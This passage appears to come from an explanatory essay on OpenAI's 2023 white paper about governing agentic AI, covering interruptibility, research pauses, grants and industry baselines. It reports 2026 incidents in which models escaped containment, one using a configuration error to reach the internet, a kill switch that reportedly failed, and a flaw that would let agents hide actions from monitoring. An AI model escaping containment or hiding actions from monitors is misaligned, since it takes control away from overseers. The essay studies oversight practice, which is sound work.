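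Codex's goals partly meet the white paper's requirement. OpenAI lets the model start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one. The model therefore has no tool for resuming a goal the user has paused. The requirement is broader, though, because this restriction covers the goal and not everything the model may already have started, such as a program running in the background.

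### OpenAI's own off switch

OpenAI runs the models behind all its agents, so it can act as the white paper's second party. It already pauses some sessions with its Astra models automatically, which resembles the "circuit breakers" that Shavit and colleagues borrowed from stock markets. OpenAI has less control when Codex runs on a user's computer. Cutting off the model would stop Codex from choosing another action, but a command that had already started could run to the end.

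The largest shutdowns so far have been of OpenAI's own research. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 and a smaller escape in September, the company stopped several kinds of work, much of it reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, after the July incident | Varied by task | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, but many Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
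| RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI described the pause on 18 August |
| Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, after the September escape | 11 days | RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's August announcement, except for the restart date, which comes from *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI reviewed the research tasks one at a time and let each resume once it met new security rules, starting with work on safety and alignment. It said the stricter rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

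The September pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, about three weeks after work resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

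OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models, but without any internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It intends to keep them offline during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. After July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, but agents it assigned to attack its defences found flaws in almost all of those services. OpenAI thus withdrew one kind of access from its own models while the rest of the work continued, as the white paper proposed users should be able to do.

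These pauses show that OpenAI can still stop its most valuable research for days or weeks and is sometimes willing to. Shavit and colleagues worried about systems that become too disruptive to shut down, like an electric grid. Pausing will disrupt more of OpenAI's work as the company relies more on its agents. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

Pausing a whole research programme is also different from stopping one agent while it is misbehaving. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that OpenAI's "kill switch failed" in the September incident. OpenAI says it contained the incident, but its later work on shutdown systems suggests that it saw room for improvement. A company can find such a fault before an emergency by regularly stopping harmless agents and timing each stop.

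An off switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

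## What came of the white paper and its research grants?

OpenAI sought outside help with agents long before METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring. On 14 December 2023 it opened a grant programme to accompany the white paper, which left thirty-five questions open.

### The grant programme

OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months through its application page, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023). It could add API credits or ChatGPT subscriptions if they would help. Researchers had 37 days, including Christmas and New Year, to write a proposal before the deadline of 20 January 2024. Anyone could apply, but OpenAI preferred academic, non-profit and independent researchers and would not fund commercial products.

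OpenAI particularly wanted research that could soon influence how companies built agents, for example within 12 months. Each of the seven practices became an area of interest.

| Practice | What OpenAI wanted researchers to work out |
|---|---|
| Suitability | How to tell whether an agent is reliable enough for a given use, particularly in critical fields |
| Limits and approval | Which actions need a person's explicit consent, and how to give that person enough context |
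| Defaults | Which behaviours and assumptions would make agents safer |
| Legibility | How to show users an agent's reasoning, check that the agent really used it, and help users find mistakes |
| Monitoring | How to make monitors reliable and hard to attack, which failures they should look for, and when a person is still needed |
| Attributability | How to verify an agent's identity in practice |
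| Interruptibility | How to keep a graceful fallback for an agent that stops in the middle of a task |

An eighth area covered the wider effects of agents, such as job losses and people relying on them too much. OpenAI also asked whether agents would help attackers more than defenders in fields such as cybersecurity, where both can use them.

The page reduced the thirty-five questions on the practices to twelve. It cut interruptibility the most, from eight questions to a single question about fallbacks.

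### Who received the money?

OpenAI planned to notify the grant winners by 9 February 2024. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk posted that April, Shavit (2024) said that OpenAI had given out "a whole bunch of large grants" and that he was looking forward to the first results. He said that a colleague called Rosie, evidently his co-author Rosie Campbell, had led the programme.

An eight-month project that began in February 2024 would have ended in October, three months before Operator came out, so the research could have arrived in time to influence OpenAI's first agents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of winners, and no paper that thanks the programme by name has turned up, so outsiders can't tell what the funded researchers found, whether they answered any of the twelve questions, or whether their work influenced the agents. Some may have thanked OpenAI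 without naming the programme, and others may have finished without publishing anything.

Winners of a larger OpenAI programme, the Superalignment Fast Grants, are much easier to find. The programme paid for research on how people can steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves, and a UMBC notice, *OpenAI research grants*, advertised it alongside the agent grants. Its grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, so the smallest was as big as the largest agent grant. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the programme had $10 million to give and accepted fewer than 2% of applicants. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also acknowledges a Superalignment grant from OpenAI. Prestige may explain part of the difference, since a university is more likely to issue a press release about a grant that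 few applicants win than about a $30,000 grant for a six-month project.

Tax records don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 covers the company's non-profit parent, which gave away $7,610,333 that year, all to organisations in the United States. Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists the non-profit's grants on its page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*. The page dates 22 of them to 2025, but they add up to exactly $7,610,333, so they are almost certainly the grants in the 2024 return.

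Fourteen of the 22 grants were Superalignment grants, worth $4.9 million together. No grant's label mentions agents. Only four grants were for $100,000 or less and, judging by their labels, these were for other purposes, such as an AI tutor for schools and help for small farms.

Another part of OpenAI most likely paid for the agent grants. It seems to have paid for some of the Superalignment grants too, because the return lists $4.9 million, about half of the $10 million OpenAI had promised, and shows no grants to foreign organisations such as Oxford. The non-profit may also have paid some of the Superalignment grants in a different year. The absence of agent grants from the return is therefore weak evidence about how many OpenAI made.

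### What OpenAI funded next

OpenAI continued to pay for outside safety research on several subjects, including agents. It gave $7.5 million, 75 times the maximum agent grant, to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for independent research.

In 2024, OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime for a separate fund, the AI Safety Fund. That December, Meridian Prime's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) invited proposals on agents' identities and listed the OpenAI white paper as relevant literature. It covered cryptographic methods for giving an agent a lasting identity, and ways to detect whether someone had tampered with that identity or taken over the agent. OpenAI's money may have gone to other projects, but the funder was using the paper as its authors intended, as a starting point for research on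 a question they couldn't answer.

In 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. Its priorities include "agentic oversight" and the most severe kinds of misuse, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). OpenAI thus still wanted outside help with agent oversight more than two years after the grants and well after it began selling agents.

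### The authors and the Operator system card

The most obvious way the white paper could have influenced the products is through the people who wrote it. The paper came from OpenAI's policy research team, which does not build products. Shavit described the team as a kind of think tank inside the company that studied how society as a whole, not only individual companies, should handle more capable AI. By the time of his talk, he had moved to another team that does not build products, the policy planning team in OpenAI's Global Affairs department.

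Some of Shavit's co-authors contributed to the Operator system card. The 39 people OpenAI thanks by name for their work on it include Sandhini Agarwal, one of the white paper's three lead authors, and the contributing authors Lama Ahmad, Alex Beutel and David Robinson. They also include Andrea Vallone, who is listed in place of Beutel in the white paper's author list on OpenAI's website. The other two lead authors, Shavit and Miles Brundage, are not among the 39.

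Five names out of 39 is a substantial overlap, but OpenAI thanks them for work on the card, which isn't the same as designing Operator's safeguards. They may also have been listed for reasons unrelated to the white paper. The host of Shavit's talk linked one co-author, evidently Ahmad, with OpenAI's network of red teamers, and red teaming is a large part of the card. Anyone who worked on safety at OpenAI in both 2023 and 2025 could easily have appeared on both lists.

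Five of the card's seven references are to OpenAI's own documents, such as its usage policies, but none is to the white paper. That would be surprising if Operator's designers had worked through the seven practices as a checklist, but less so if they had absorbed the ideas from colleagues, because people rarely cite conversations.

### Where OpenAI says the safeguards came from

OpenAI has described other origins for its safeguards. It says it drew on earlier product releases, red teaming and its own tests to identify Operator's risks, with advice from its legal, security and policy teams. The policy teams could have brought in the white paper's ideas, though Operator's system card doesn't describe their advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's safeguards expand on Operator's. In an update on its work with government testers, it says its safeguards for agents also drew on lessons from its efforts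 to prevent biological misuse, which included having outsiders try to break the protections.

These accounts are compatible with some influence from the paper, but they don't credit it. They also suggest that OpenAI learned a good deal from running products and watching people attack them, which it could not have done for these agents when the paper came out in 2023 because they didn't exist yet.

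### Would OpenAI have built the same safeguards anyway?

Many of the safeguards were already common practice. Shavit told his audience that the practices "should not surprise anybody" and that anyone who had built AI systems would find them intuitive. He also believed that no OpenAI system could then start a financial transaction without a review. If he was right, OpenAI already required approval for payments nine months before it released Operator, and the paper may have described the company's existing practices as much as it proposed new ones.

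Researchers outside OpenAI were taking similar precautions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) came out in the same month as the white paper, so its experiments are very unlikely to have been based on it. The experimenters had a person approve every action an agent took while browsing the web. They sometimes let the agent take several steps at once on other work that was routine or low-risk. They also had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to contact someone who hadn't consented. Operator later worked in much the same way.

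Sandboxing also predates the white paper. Codex relies on security features of macOS and Linux that keep any untrusted program away from a user's files, whether or not it uses a language model. An engineer who had never heard of the white paper would probably have chosen the same tools.

Whether OpenAI adopted the less obvious ideas is a better test of the paper's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that followed the paper had a 99% chance of building confirmations, and one that had never read it had a 95% chance. Seeing confirmations would then multiply the odds that the company followed the paper by only 1.04. For a fallback prepared before the agent starts, the chances might be 40% and 5%. Finding one would multiply the odds by eight, and finding none would multiply them by 0.63. Someone who started with even odds and saw confirmations but no fallback would then put the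 chance that the company followed the paper at about 40%.

OpenAI built the obvious practices, such as confirmations, sandboxes and a stop button, but it has not publicly described a prepared fallback, a minimum time for reviewing a risky action, or an identifier for each running agent. However, the Operator card sorts risks into much the same three categories as the white paper. The paper could well have influenced that choice, though security specialists could arrive at the same categories by themselves.

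The paper probably had some influence through the people who worked on both documents, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI designed its agents around it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its internal policy on which Operator actions needed confirmation, along with the policy's sources.

### Does the agreed baseline exist?

The paper could have succeeded even if it had never influenced OpenAI's own products, because it was meant to get the whole industry to agree on a baseline. Shavit said in his talk that this agreement mattered more than the technical details.

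Shavit was less clear about who would bring about the agreement. When a family doctor in the audience asked what the next steps were and how OpenAI would involve users, he admitted that he was recommending work he wasn't personally driving. He thought doctors and nurses could set out their expectations through their existing professional bodies, and hoped others would take this on. His answer helps explain why one company's list of seven practices did not become a standard. A standard needs someone to convene the parties, settle the thirty-five open questions well enough to write rules, and update the rules as agents improve.

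The courts can fill part of the gap. Shavit's example was an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. The airline, the deployer in the white paper's terms, had to answer for its system even though nobody had agreed on a baseline. But Shavit didn't think waiting for judges was good enough. A ruling comes after the harm, and one about a discount doesn't settle which of a shopping agent's purchases need approval.

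Shavit had more hope for reputation. Another audience member, who had worked on risk frameworks at Stanford, said the hardest part was getting companies to adopt and enforce them. Shavit replied that this was easier with agents than with other problems in AI governance, because customers notice when an agent buys the wrong thing and tell their friends. He said governments have to insist on tests for dangerous capabilities because customers don't choose a chatbot by how well its maker did them. He imagined a "Yelp for agents", where companies could compete by showing which safeguards they had adopted.

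This argument works best for harm that falls on the customer. Users will complain if they lose $2,000 on a plane ticket, but they may never find out that their agent damaged a stranger's website. The victims of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, weren't choosing between agents. Customers also dislike some safeguards, so market pressure can lower standards as well as raise them. Reviewers complained about Operator's confirmations, and OpenAI relaxed Codex's ban on internet access after users asked for more freedom.

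The nearest thing to Shavit's idea is the AI Agent Index. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a small team of researchers collected and annotated the information about each agent, including Chinese agents, and two of the researchers received stipends from MATS, a research programme. The Index lets a customer or a regulator compare safety features that companies would otherwise describe in their own ways, or not at all. This is useful for setting a baseline, because people need to know what normal practice is before they can agree on it.

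But a catalogue of what companies do doesn't oblige them to do it. If nine agents out of ten asked before every payment, the maker of the tenth wouldn't have broken any agreement. Even OpenAI hasn't settled on a single practice for its own agents, so the industry as a whole probably hasn't either. ChatGPT agent signed its requests to websites, while the Index found no way that Codex identifies itself.

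Events in Australia also suggest that the industry has no agreed baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves whether to tell the victims of an incident, and the offence proposed after the Medicare break-in leaves the meaning of "reasonable steps" to the courts. Lawyers could point to the white paper as evidence of what OpenAI considered prudent in 2023. The company could reply that it wrote the paper to start a discussion, that the practices it proposed were tentative, and that no one had agreed to them.
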